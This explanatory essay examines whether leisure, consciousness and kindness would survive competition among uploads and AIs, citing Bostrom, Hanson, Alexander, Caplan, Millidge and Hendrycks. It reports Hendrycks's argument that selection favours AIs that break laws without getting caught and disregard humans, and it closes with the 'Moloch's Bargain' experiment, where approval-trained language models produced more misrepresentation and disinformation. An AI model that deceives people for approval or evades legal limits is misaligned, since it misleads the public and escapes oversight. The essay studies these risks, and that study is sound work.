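Elementary population mathematics gives the speed of selection. Let E be the number of agents who spend something on activities they enjoy for their own sake, and F the number who spend everything on growth. If the two types grow at constant rates g_E and g_F, then E(t) = E₀ exp(g_E t) and F(t) = F₀ exp(g_F t). Dividing one by the other gives the odds of finding the slower type:

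E(t)/F(t) = (E₀/F₀) × exp(−(g_F − g_E)t)

Only the difference between the growth rates matters. If crowding reduces both rates by the same amount, the difference stays the same and the odds fall just as quickly. Selection can therefore continue in a population that has stopped growing.

Suppose the E agents spend 10 percent of their income on leisure and therefore grow at 0.9 times the rate of their rivals. They start with a majority of 99 to 1. They are down to half the population when (g_F − g_E)t equals the natural logarithm of 99, which is about 4.6. Since the difference in rates is a tenth of g_F, this takes about 66 rival doublings. The same calculation gives these times for other amounts of leisure:

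| Income spent on leisure | Rival doublings until E falls from 99% to 50% | If rivals double daily | If rivals double monthly | If rivals double every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 663 | 1.8 years | 55 years | 16,600 years |
| 10% | 66 | 66 days | 5.5 years | 1,650 years |
| 50% | 13 | 13 days | 13 months | 330 years |

With 10 percent spent on leisure, a majority that would last more than sixteen centuries among humans could disappear in a little over two months among uploads that double daily. Monthly doubling is probably more realistic, since daily doubling could not last once copies had used up the spare resources. Even at the monthly rate, the majority could disappear in five and a half years.

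Starting with fewer rivals does not help E much. If only one agent in a million belonged to the faster type, E would lose its majority after the rivals had doubled about 199 times, which is three times as long as before. Bostrom considers it safe to assume that at least some people alive today would upload, make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if this helped them spread.

These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. They assume that every copy keeps its type, growth rates never change, and nobody intervenes. They also assume that growth is proportional to the income an agent reinvests, which fits an upload buying computers better than it fits a human family. The most important assumption is that leisure has no effect on productivity. Hanson expects selection to favour whatever gives a lineage the highest long-term return, and he counts some leisure as an investment. If an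 agent spent a tenth of its time resting and this made it a tenth more productive, it would lose little or nothing. He expects the most enthusiastic copiers to become more numerous for a while, but eventually to lose out in both wealth and numbers.

Persuasion could also change the result. In the 10 percent example, the slower type would keep its majority if about 7 percent of its rivals took up leisure during each doubling period and nobody converted the other way. Bostrom notes that even occasional conversions away from leisure would have to be balanced by at least as many toward it. This may be quite achievable among humans, since many people leave the groups they were born into, but uploads that can double in a month have much less time in each generation to change their minds.

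### Two ways to be outcompeted

A falling share does not necessarily mean falling numbers. During the 66 doublings in the example, the leisured agents also double about 60 times. They would lose their majority but become vastly more numerous if there were room for both types to grow this much. If resources were fixed, their rivals would grow at their expense until no leisured agents remained.

Agents can therefore be outcompeted absolutely, by dying out, or relatively, by holding a shrinking share. Bostrom drew this distinction in 2002 and later applied it to eudaemonic agents, his term for agents that keep consciousness and activities worth pursuing for their own sake.

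He doubts eudaemonic agents could keep what they had while their share shrank. Powerful rivals might take their property by force, or persuade governments to pass laws that favoured the rivals. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but since they would be less productive, he expects more resources to flow away from them than towards them. Strict property rights would help, but they protect only what somebody already owns. New territory would mostly go to the faster-growing agents, because they would get there first.

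Bostrom also counts it as a disaster if eudaemonic agents' share shrinks, because they could have made better use of the space, sunlight and matter that their rivals consumed first. He compares those rivals to a fire. On this view, the survival of a few eudaemonic agents is little comfort if their rivals consume most of the resources.

But a falling share isn't always a loss. Bostrom writes later in the paper that the goal should be to maximise the total resources of eudaemonic agents, or at least keep them above zero, and that other agents might help by making the economy larger. One percent of an economy that has grown a thousandfold is worth ten times the entire original economy. A shrinking share is therefore a disaster only if eudaemonic agents would otherwise have ended up with more. That is plausible for stars and planets, which only one party can use, but less so for wealth that would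 not exist without the rivals' work.

Hanson is much more relaxed about the same prospect. He advises people who do not want many copies of themselves to get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage", and thinks almost everyone could gain from uploads if they owned shares in the firms that lent uploads money. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group post on Bostrom's book, similarly suggests that biological humans would do quite well if they owned some capital, kept most of it safe from thieves and did not multiply too much. Both compare people's future wealth with what they have now, whereas Bostrom compares it with what they could have had, so he can agree that they would be rich and still call the outcome a disaster.

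### If somebody controls the copying

Governments would probably not allow unlimited copying. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. A society with such machines would presumably restrict births, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond that covered the child's needs or by issuing a limited number of permits. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, think the arrival of digital minds would force a similar choice, and they prefer population controls. Without controls, vast numbers of new minds might receive only the minimum they needed to work, and be shut down as soon as they no longer paid for themselves.

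Rules like these could keep incomes above subsistence, but they would not necessarily stop selection. If every copy requires a bond, agents who give up leisure can save for the next bond sooner, and if the government auctions permits, they can bid more. The odds stop changing only when the two types grow at the same rate. A government could equalize the rates by giving each lineage permits in proportion to its current size or, in the 10 percent example, by taxing away a tenth of what the faster type reinvests. Bostrom also prefers taxes and subsidies to a complete ban, which would sacrifice too much useful work.

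A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* proposed that all the copies of one person share a single vote and a fixed basic income, so a lineage that copied itself too often would impoverish only its own members. Others asked what would happen to copies that had changed and wanted to leave the lineage, since each departure would create another claim on the basic income. The proposer suggested a yearly quota of departures, tied to economic growth. Another commenter pointed out that most minds might still be poor, because the lineages that chose to have many poor members would contain most of the population.

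All these rules need someone to enforce them. Hanson thinks a ban in one country would only delay uploading until another country allowed it, and that some people would make copies in secret. Shulman expects a country with few restrictions to gain such an economic and military lead that others would abandon their own rules, unless something like a singleton prevented it. Computers would keep getting cheaper during a delay, and Hanson argues that this would make the eventual change more sudden and give the first people to upload a larger advantage over everyone else.

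Private ownership of copies would also remove the limit set by an upload's own judgment. The contract lawyer stops copying herself when she thinks the next copy's life would not be worth living, but an owner who did not need her consent could continue as long as each copy earned more than it cost to run. Competing owners would drive down the price of legal work much as free uploads would, but the owners would keep any surplus.

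An owner with exclusive rights to an unusually good uploaded lawyer would have a reason to make fewer copies and keep the price high, just as a software company charges far more than it costs to make one more copy of its program. Hanson expects some families of copies to make this decision centrally. Shulman thinks a lineage with stable shared values could limit its own copying without help from the courts and spend the profits on improving its skills. Restraint could therefore be a competitive advantage, but only until someone stole a copy. Hanson warns that a single theft could let pirates make millions more copies and force them to work under torture.

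Under any of these arrangements, the minds that are copied most are still the ones that earn the most for whoever controls the copying. Ownership may even strengthen the selection, since an owner can copy only the most obedient upload. Hanson thinks treating uploads as property would be especially unwise, because he expects people whom society has kept apart or enslaved to be more likely to turn violent than those who can live, work and trade with everyone else.

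## Would consciousness and leisure survive the competition?

If the most profitable minds are copied the most, the value of the future depends on what those minds are like. Bostrom's two scenarios, the loss of consciousness and a life of nothing but drudgery, both rest on assumptions about which minds are most efficient. He offers them as possibilities and thinks we have no strong reason to believe or doubt that evolution would lead to them by default.

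### The mindless outsourcers

The first scenario begins with ordinary uploads competing for work. Advances in neuroscience then let engineers isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. These modules may need training before they can communicate. Those that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pushes the rest to adopt it too. An upload then has little reason to do its own arithmetic when it can rent a better module. It also hires a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it hires an executive module, which scans its goals and manages its personal life and finances to suit them.

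Each of these purchases makes sense to the upload at the time. Some uploads would rather do things for themselves, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out. Eventually only a network of modules selling each other services remains. The network may be more intricate and intelligent than anything alive today, but if nothing in it is conscious, no one enjoys the wealth it produces.

Bostrom compares the network to a company or a state. Most people think a company has no feelings beyond those of the people in it, and they would close one down without remorse if it benefited nobody. They also see nothing wrong with deleting a piece of code, or with a surgeon removing a diseased part of a brain to help the rest. So it isn't obvious that either a vast colony of modules or a single module deserves moral concern.

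The scenario depends on two assumptions about efficient minds. The first is that mental functions separate cleanly enough to trade. If a mathematics module works well only with a language module made to fit it, and both need a matching executive module, the most efficient package may be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom mentions as background a similar explanation economists give for why firms exist. A firm does for itself whatever would cost more to buy, including the cost of dealing with suppliers. An upload would likewise keep any function that needed constant contact with the rest of its mind. Bostrom accepts that standard modules might be almost unworkable, but sees no good reason to be confident that they are. Human-type minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which cannot copy a skill or send large amounts of data to another brain.

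The other requirement is that the efficient arrangement lacks consciousness. This does not follow from the first, because some of the modules or the whole network might be conscious. Bostrom asks readers to imagine that neither is, and gives much less argument for this than for the trade in modules.

The writer Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, expects minds to shed much of what we value once technology makes it unnecessary. His analogy is a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and kept repeating this. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat, so strands that had lost the unnecessary parts copied themselves faster. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220. The experiment shows how thoroughly selection can remove useless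 parts, but not that consciousness is useless. Uploads would also have to do difficult work to pay for their computers, whereas Spiegelman's RNA only had to copy itself.

### All work and no fun

Consciousness survives in Bostrom's second scenario. People enjoy jokes, games, art, sex, friendship and parenting for their own sake, but in the future the fittest workers might be those who do only repetitive work aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

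This scenario requires only that time spent on enjoyable things never improves work enough to make up for the time lost, whichever theory of consciousness is right and whether or not minds split into modules. For humans, this assumption is false. Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), cites research on mental fatigue. Performance falls by about 0.1 percent per minute of work and recovers by about 1 percent per minute of rest, so roughly a tenth of the working day should go to breaks.

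Copying offers a way around this. Alexander describes an uploaded surgeon who sleeps for one night, after which her employer saves a copy of her. The copy operates until she is tired, then the employer deletes her and starts another from the same save, so the surgeon never has to sleep again. Holidays can work the same way. One upload takes a holiday every day, and every morning her employer makes a thousand copies of her, who work for 24 hours before he deletes them. Only about 0.1 percent of the time these minds experience is holiday, yet every worker remembers a life of almost constant leisure, so whether leisure has survived depends on whether we measure it by time spent or by what the workers remember.

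### Play and art as signals

Humans already do much that seems useless, and Bostrom considers whether future minds might do the same. The mismatch between our evolved traits and our present environment cannot fully explain dancing and joking, because our Pleistocene ancestors did such things too. A common evolutionary explanation is that these activities are hard-to-fake signals. A peacock must be healthy to carry a huge tail, so peahens have evolved to find such tails attractive. If future minds also need to prove their qualities to one another, play or even consciousness might survive as a way to do so.

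Bostrom gives reasons for doubt. Many of the extravagant displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need because they would reproduce by copying. There may also be ways to prove one's qualities that take fewer resources. Professional lenders already care more about bank statements than about designer suits and Rolex watches, and in future an auditing firm might inspect a client directly and certify what it found. Honest clients could then prove their qualities without using many resources, although lying to the auditor would still take a lot.

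Finally, he suggests that even if the displays survived, they might be ugly or destructive rather than beautiful. At potlatch ceremonies, rival chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth. Gang violence can also be a display.

The doubt about mating is the weakest, since people also display to win allies and prestige, and Bostrom cites the Moon landings as an example. Auditing is a more serious threat to display among uploads, whose minds are files that an inspector could read. But an upload who opens its mind to an auditor risks the piracy Hanson warned about, so some uploads might prefer to display their abilities instead, for example by telling jokes.

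### Would the workers enjoy it?

A life of pure work might be pleasant. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns readers not to imagine how they would feel in an upload's place, because an owner could adjust a worker's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. If owners want the highest return, they will choose whichever mood makes workers most productive, so the workers' happiness depends on how much it improves their work.

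Surveys give some reason to hope that happiness would survive. People around the world rate their happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, and report more good moods than bad ones. If moderate happiness has been adaptive for humans in so many places and occupations, it might also be adaptive for future minds like ours. Bostrom thinks this inference is weak because what suited hunter-gatherers in Africa may not suit modified uploads in virtual reality. Cheerfulness may have evolved partly to show others that one was healthy and well liked. If so, humans may be more cheerful than their work requires, and an employer could benefit from making workers less cheerful. Joyful people may also be more prone to impractical ideas, which most employers do not want, and workers anxiously fixated on avoiding mistakes might get more done.

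At worst, Bostrom imagines an upload running at full speed on a treadmill, with no break until its death more than 49 years away. At best, uploads could work in virtual mountaintop palaces, free of illness and bad smells. If joyful eagerness were the most productive state of mind, the upload economy "could be quite paradisiacal". He does not claim to know which is more likely.

A world without consciousness would contain nothing good or bad, so a world full of uploads who wish they had never been born would be worse. Bostrom suggests that it might be desirable for minds to have some way to escape into oblivion if life became permanently not worth living.

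He also describes how consciousness could be lost without a market in modules. Pleasure and pain may not be the best way to motivate a complex artificial agent, which might do better with explicitly stated goals. Owners could keep improving their uploads until little of the original human design was left, or replace them with AI that was never modelled on a brain.

### The dispute over Hanson's uploads

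Hanson thinks most uploads could have lives worth living despite wages near subsistence. They would not have to suffer hunger, exhaustion, illness or dirt. Most of their jobs would be at least modestly challenging, because machines would do the simplest work. Being poor would carry little shame because nearly everyone would be poor. Uploads could enjoy excellent entertainment in their free time and retire comfortably once they were no longer competitive.

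Alexander had rejected this picture two years before Hanson's book appeared. In Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he argued that if minds compete at the edge of survival and can edit themselves and each other, competition is bound to remove whatever is not as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies. The title refers to Bostrom's phrase for an economy with no conscious beings, a "Disneyland with no children".

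Alexander's 2016 review explains how the editing might work. Hanson expects that employers and uploads could make small changes to minds, such as a switch that turns off sexual desire. Alexander adds that uploads could be kept on stimulants permanently. An upload has no body for the drugs to damage, and if they damage its mind, its employer can restore a saved copy. He also imagines an employer directly controlling a worker's reward centre, which he considers worse than slavery. Together, these changes could produce workers who never think, or want to think, about anything except the task in front of them. As with copying, only a few people would need to agree to the changes.

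Alexander sees little difference between such a society and what he calls an "Ascended Economy", an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars and replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with an algorithm and its chief executive with a program. Banks run by algorithms replace the shareholders, who wanted yachts. The batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies, instead of into family cars. The economy keeps growing, and may even expand into space, but nobody benefits from it.

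In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson argues that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Breaks make people more productive even when they are already well motivated. People whose minds wander notice problems and opportunities that they would miss if they stayed focused. Workers who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex can help with that. Hanson's best example is Alexander himself, who at the time combined a demanding job as a psychiatrist with writing long essays. Hanson doubts that Alexander would be much more productive if drugs made him forget sex and daydream less, and thinks many copies of him, much as he is, would be in demand in an upload economy.

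This is a good reason not to expect the first uploads to be mindless drudges, but a weaker one for their successors, and Hanson offers no long-term assurances. One reader of his reply pointed out that a company would prefer an upload that did the same work with 10 percent less processing power. Copies of that single upload could take over an industry, and the researchers who modified it could charge 5 percent of its wages until someone did better. Many researchers would therefore look for parts of the mind to trim. A wandering mind may be useful, as Hanson argues, without being the most efficient way to find problems.

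In a 2016 review of Hanson's book for Econlib, Caplan asks why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850 and were still recognisably like us. He expects uploads to be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today, but finds Caplan's extreme version implausible. Caplan later checked five random pages of the book and judged 80 percent of it wrong. By Hanson's count, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, the figure was 63 percent, and half of those errors arose only because Caplan took uploads to be literally robot-like.

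Caplan also asks why owners would not use pain. Hanson says that, according to research on motivation, threats of pain are useful only for the most routine physical labour, and that nobody gets good work out of the world's most productive people by torturing them. In his rejoinder on Econlib (2016), Caplan objects that the workers in this research were free to quit. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, feared execution, and built a bomb quickly.

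On Bet On It, Caplan offers an explanation for why slave owners have often added rewards to punishments. Owners don't know how much each slave can do, so a high quota makes them punish many people who could never have met it. An owner who killed every slave below the 90th percentile would kill 90 percent of them. Uploads remove this problem. Caplan suggests that an employer could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieve, and then punish any later copy that does worse.

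The argument about information is the stronger part of Caplan's case, because it depends on copying, which no past slave owner could do. The Soviet example is only one project, and it doesn't show that the scientists would have done worse without the fear. Hanson says only that we lack good reason to expect most uploads to be slaves.

In his summary for Econlib (2016), Caplan writes that if simulated humans are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish". But he doubts they would be conscious, and according to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he does not think robots can be conscious at all. He therefore calls the scenario very bright, since biological humans would own most of the wealth and the suffering would not be real. On his view, the uploads lack consciousness from the start, but their economy still benefits conscious beings as long as biological humans are there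 to enjoy it.

Much of this dispute is about facts. Hanson disagrees with Alexander about whether a drugged and trimmed mind would do better work than a whole one, and with Caplan about whether frightened workers would do better than willing ones. If Hanson is right, uploads will still have friends, daydreams and some free time, and Alexander has much less to object to. If Alexander is right, Hanson cannot defend the uploads by comparing them with admired workaholics, because workaholics can still think about things other than work.

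Their disagreement about values remains even if the uploads are happy. Alexander admits that a utilitarian would find it hard to fault a world of people who love working eighteen hours a day because employers selected people who feel that way. He objects anyway, noting that Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* also has low crime and full employment. He grants that his values may be provincial and arbitrary, but wants to defend them because they are his. Hanson accepts that readers who reject the upload future may be true to their own deepest values, but he asks them first to consider it from the uploads' point of view, including what the uploads enjoy and take pride in. Alexander could do that and still object, because employers would have chosen the uploads partly for their contentment.

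### Is consciousness any use?

A reader of Caplan's review on Econlib thought the problem of miserable or rebellious uploads was easy to solve, since anyone who could emulate a whole brain would surely know how to remove its self-awareness and keep the intellect. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain for self-awareness that could be cut out while the rest kept working. The reader agreed, but expected this to change once researchers had an endless supply of minds to experiment on.

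Carlsmith suggested in his 2025 talk that consciousness might be much harder to lose. It may come with any intelligent mind that can introspect a little and has a basic model of itself and the world, rather than being a luxury like a holiday that ruthless competition eliminates, as the pessimistic view holds. Power-maximizers would have to build spaceships and keep learning, so their world might contain a great deal of consciousness. Carlsmith calls this an open question, and he is less hopeful about pleasure.

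Bostrom's comparison with companies is a problem for this suggestion. A large company keeps accounts of itself, forecasts its own sales and revises its plans, but few people think it is conscious. One reply is that the real self-modelling happens in the heads of its employees. That reply doesn't work for a network of unconscious modules. If such a network modelled itself as well as a company does, either the network as a whole would be conscious or self-modelling would not be enough for consciousness.

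Whether competition would preserve consciousness depends less on whether it is useful than on whether a mind could do the same work with fewer resources without it. Blood is red because of haemoglobin, which carries oxygen. The colour does little for most animals, but it persists because haemoglobin is useful. Antarctic icefish, which live in cold, oxygen-rich water, have lost both the haemoglobin and the colour. Consciousness might likewise be useless and survive as a by-product of something minds need, until a more efficient design replaces it. Or it might be useful and still disappear because something else does the job better, as horses disappeared from city streets.

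Some evidence comes from what people can do without awareness. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual part of the brain can point to objects that they say they cannot see. Tasks that people can never do unconsciously, perhaps solving an unfamiliar problem in many steps, would be more informative. A stable list of such tasks would suggest that consciousness, or something closely tied to it, helps human brains do them, but it would not show that a designed mind needs consciousness for the same tasks.

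The answer also depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. According to global workspace theory, a thought is conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Any mind made of specialised modules might need a similar kind of broadcast, although modules trading in a market could send each message only to the module that paid for it. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, not on the program it runs. If so, uploads on ordinary computers would have almost no consciousness for competition to remove.

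In a 2014 post, Alexander imagines consciousness coming back after competition has destroyed it. When every agent does only what is most productive, their behaviour might become as regular as physics. Patterns in the activity of billions of them might then start to copy themselves, evolve and eventually think, much as life arose from chemistry. The new minds would study the economy beneath them as we study matter. He warns that the post descends into "total crackpottery", and adds that the new minds might fall into the same competitive trap. Even if he were right, the process would not bring back the people or pleasures already lost.

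Asking uploads whether they were still conscious would not settle the question, because a language module trained on human speech would go on talking about its feelings whether or not it had any. If an upload started using such a module before losing consciousness, its conversation might not change. Its customers would get the same work, so they would have no commercial reason to investigate.

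## Would care for others survive the competition?

An upload could be conscious and enjoy its work but still be indifferent to everyone else. Alexander expects competition to remove love along with art and hobbies. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made probably the strongest case against this in a talk in San Diego in December 2025. He argued that harsh competition produced human kindness, friendship and fairness, so more competition need not destroy them.

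### Kindness as a competitive advantage

Our ancestors, like other species, evolved under Malthusian conditions. If such conditions leave only the drive to reproduce, it is hard to see how humans came to value anything else. Millidge explains these other values as products of cooperation. Where everyone fights alone, a few who form a group soon have more power than any individual. The group lasts only if its members help each other and restrain cheats, so selection favours feelings that make them do so. Affection leads an animal to help a friend who may later help it, and anger makes people punish those who break the social contract. Millidge even defends envy, because it makes people resist anyone who is becoming powerful enough to ignore the rest. Societies then turn these feelings into ideals they can teach, such as duty and justice.

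Other mammals seem to feel affection too, and cooperation has evolved independently many times. Millidge therefore thinks that a society of digital minds might arrive at similar values.

Millidge also disagrees with Alexander about spare resources, which Alexander thinks have protected art and leisure. Millidge thinks they mostly allow random drift, usually toward strange things that we don't value either. A commenter on Millidge's talk agreed that spare resources don't reliably produce goodness, but said that competition doesn't either: "No such force exists." Another commenter said that competition can produce goodness, and did in the human case, but that this depends on the circumstances.

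The human case is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bostrom points out that observers can only live where intelligence evolved. The same may be true of kindness, since only a fairly cooperative species is likely to develop the language and culture needed to discuss the question. If so, anyone who asks it would belong to a kind species even if competition rarely produces one, so we can learn little from our own kindness about how often it does.

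Cooperation in other animals is better evidence, because we could have existed without it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes vampire bats that regurgitate blood for members of their group who failed to feed that night. Such cases suggest that competition on Earth often produces cooperation. But Bostrom's other objection still applies: friendship and love were adaptive in our evolutionary past, but may not be in the future.

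### Why one type need not win

Millidge argues that selection in nature rarely picks a single best type. If it always did, kindness could survive only if that type were kind. Plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in water that is much the same everywhere, yet the ocean contains a huge variety of them. One reason is that an organism with limited energy cannot be best at everything. Another is that each new species creates opportunities for others.

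Millidge puts most weight on frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. In the negative form, each member of a type does worse as the type's share of the population grows (Christie and McNickle, 2023, *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution*). This lets rare types spread and keeps common ones from driving out the rest. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* gives the example of predators that learn to look for the most common kind of prey and overlook rarer kinds.

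The hawk–dove game, a standard model in biology, shows how this could protect peaceable agents. Suppose two uploads want the same $100 contract. Two peaceable uploads split it and get $50 each. A ruthless upload takes all of it from a peaceable one. Two ruthless uploads fight, and the loser suffers $200 of damage, so each loses $50 on average. If a share *h* of the population is ruthless, the average results are:

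- ruthless: 100(1 − *h*) − 50*h* = 100 − 150*h*
- peaceable: 50(1 − *h*) = 50 − 50*h*

These are equal when *h* is one half. Below that, ruthless uploads do better and spread, and above it they meet each other too often and decline. The earlier calculation, in which leisured uploads steadily lost ground, assumed that their rivals' advantage never changed. Here the advantage disappears when *h* reaches one half, so the peaceable type survives.

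The protection depends on fights being expensive. If losing cost only $80, two ruthless uploads would gain $10 each on average, ruthless uploads would do better than peaceable ones at every value of *h*, and the peaceable type would die out. Uploads with saved copies of themselves might have less to lose from a fight than animals do.

Variety in nature does not prove that negative frequency dependence is at work. *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding* lists other processes that can maintain variety, such as differences between habitats. Variety also does not guarantee kindness. Plankton are diverse and presumably have no values, and a diverse future could contain a thousand kinds of agent that are all ruthless.

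### Would digital minds meet the conditions?

Millidge lists six conditions for cooperative values to evolve: roughly equal power, gains from trade, a need to deter defection, memory and reputation, good communication, and limited computing power. He is unsure whether AIs would meet all of them. Uploads raise many of the same doubts, although they would start with human values.

Memory is probably the easiest way to sustain cooperation. When the same players meet repeatedly in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can do well with tit-for-tat. The standard version cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, though Millidge favours a more forgiving one. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 points each per round, two traitors earn 1 each, and a traitor who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. If pairs play *n* rounds on average, tit-for-tat players earn more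 than players who always betray once their share of the population exceeds 1/(2*n* − 3). That is about 6 percent with ten rounds and half a percent with a hundred. A small group of cooperators could therefore take over a population of traitors, provided its members meet the same partners often enough.

Digital minds could keep perfect records and might live indefinitely, which would make the game very long. Copying complicates reputation, because a cheat could delete the guilty copy and start a fresh one, but others could hold the whole lineage responsible. Communication should not be a problem, since Millidge expects AIs to pass mental states directly to one another, which he compares to telepathy.

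Gains from trade are less certain. People want many different things, so they can usually find something to exchange. Millidge contrasts them with an AI that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staplers, which would have much less to trade with each other. Uploads would begin with the full range of human wants, but selection might narrow it if Hanson is right that lenders would look for people with extreme values. Copying also offers an alternative to trade, because an agent that can fill every job with its own copies has less need of partners. One commenter on Millidge's talk described "zombie dynamics", in which an AI that acquires more chips runs more copies of itself, which then go after more resources.

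Equal power matters because it lets the weak unite against a bully. An upload lineage with 40 percent of all power would be stronger than any of six rivals with 10 percent each, but weaker than the six together. Millidge thinks human empires stopped growing largely because rulers could not trust their servants. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer new land had to worry that the general would want to be pharaoh. A digital ruler could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it, so power might become much more concentrated than it ever has among humans. The copies might still diverge and start reproducing for their own benefit, a danger Millidge calls "mind cancer".

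Digital minds might also lose the many human values that exist to discourage lying and cheating, since agents that could read each other's thoughts might hardly need them. Millidge thinks this loss might even be good. Bostrom considers a related possibility in which advanced agents use mind-scanning to commit verifiably and permanently to an alliance. If war broke out between coalitions, some eudaemonic agents might negotiate a place on the winning side and be safe from then on, whether or not their allies cared about them.

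Agents might merge instead of trading. Millidge suggests that a growing super-mind would have to offer values that newcomers could share. A commenter replied that an agent with 1 percent of the bargaining power could gain from joining a mind that gave its goals 1 percent of the weight. Kindness would then survive in proportion to the bargaining power of the agents who valued it, regardless of how much it appealed to the others.

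The last condition is limited computing power. "Thou shalt not steal" is a useful rule partly because it is hard to work out which thefts would go unpunished. A mind that could work this out every time would not need the rule. Millidge thinks a society of such minds would still cooperate and look something like a civilisation, but would have no values in the moral philosopher's sense. Competition might delay the loss of these values, since uploads near subsistence would have to pay for every calculation and following a simple rule takes fewer calculations.

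### Is calculated cooperation friendship?

A commenter on the talk objected that breaking such rules doesn't take a superintelligence. The commenter had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, heard about a better one, and switched. People often drop habits that are no longer useful. Someone who was friendly only out of habit might take a little longer to betray an ally than someone who calculated every move, but the commenter counts neither as a real friend. Real friendship means caring about the friend for their own sake, and the commenter wants the distant future to contain that kind of care.

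Uploads would start with an advantage, because evolution has already given humans this kind of care. Genes cannot encode in advance which favours a friend will return, so humans evolved to want their friends to do well for its own sake. An accurate copy of a human brain would want this too. Whether it lasted would depend on whether lineages that care spread as fast as lineages that help others only when they calculate a benefit to themselves.

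Mind-reading might help agents that care about others. An agent that cooperates only out of self-interest can cheat whenever it is safe, as long as its thoughts are private. If partners can inspect its mind, they will see that it would betray them for enough gain, and may prefer someone who would not. But partners would be looking for reliability, and an agent with a fixed, unfeeling commitment to honour its contracts would offer that without spending time caring for its friends.

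Another commenter, like Bostrom, gave the example of corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements but do not matter for their own sake. The behaviour Millidge expects to evolve could therefore be widespread in a future with no affection, or with no conscious beings to feel it.

### Those with nothing to offer

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, stated the opposing view more than two years before Millidge's talk. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because AI systems will vary and companies and armies will copy the most successful ones. He also argues that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only not to get caught breaking it, the second AI has more options and will generally do better. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, Hendrycks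 expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

Hendrycks considers the main ways cooperation evolves and finds that each could leave humans out. Reciprocity works only while both sides have something to offer, and AIs may have as little reason to cooperate with us as we have to cooperate with ravens. Animals help their relatives, but we are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. Competition between groups makes members loyal to each other and vicious to outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees.

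Moral reasoning might make AIs kinder, but only if moral truths exist and can be discovered by reason, those truths are good for humans, and AIs choose to act on them. Hendrycks thinks it would be foolish to bet on all three. A utilitarian AI, for example, might decide that replacing people with happier machines was the most efficient way to increase pleasure.

Much of this is compatible with Millidge's argument, since Hendrycks also expects AIs to cooperate with each other. He argues that cooperation between equals doesn't protect the weak. The same could happen among uploads without any AI. Copies of one person might be devoted to each other, since helping a copy spreads the helper's own traits, but have no use for an upload whose skills were out of date. That upload might find some work, but not enough to pay for its computer.

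People sometimes care for those who can never help them in return, including strangers and animals, so evolved kindness can reach further than self-interest requires. But people also eat animals, and one commenter on Millidge's talk found our treatment of other species a discouraging precedent. Another warned that the human habit of cooperating even when we gain nothing from it makes us exploitable, and would collapse once it faced selfish agents that copy themselves quickly. Millidge's mechanism does least to protect kindness to the helpless, because nobody loses an ally by withholding it.

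### An experiment with simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran a small experiment to test whether competition for approval makes language models less honest. They had two small models write sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for candidates and social media posts about news stories, with instructions to stay faithful to the source material. The models wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. Another language model played these people from short biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning versions. In a variant, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

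They tested the trained models on 1,024 new examples per task. A separate model looked for misrepresentation in the sales pitches and for numbers in the speeches and posts that were missing from the source, which El and Zou counted as disinformation. The variant produced these results:

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Problem | Rate before training | Rate after training |
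|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

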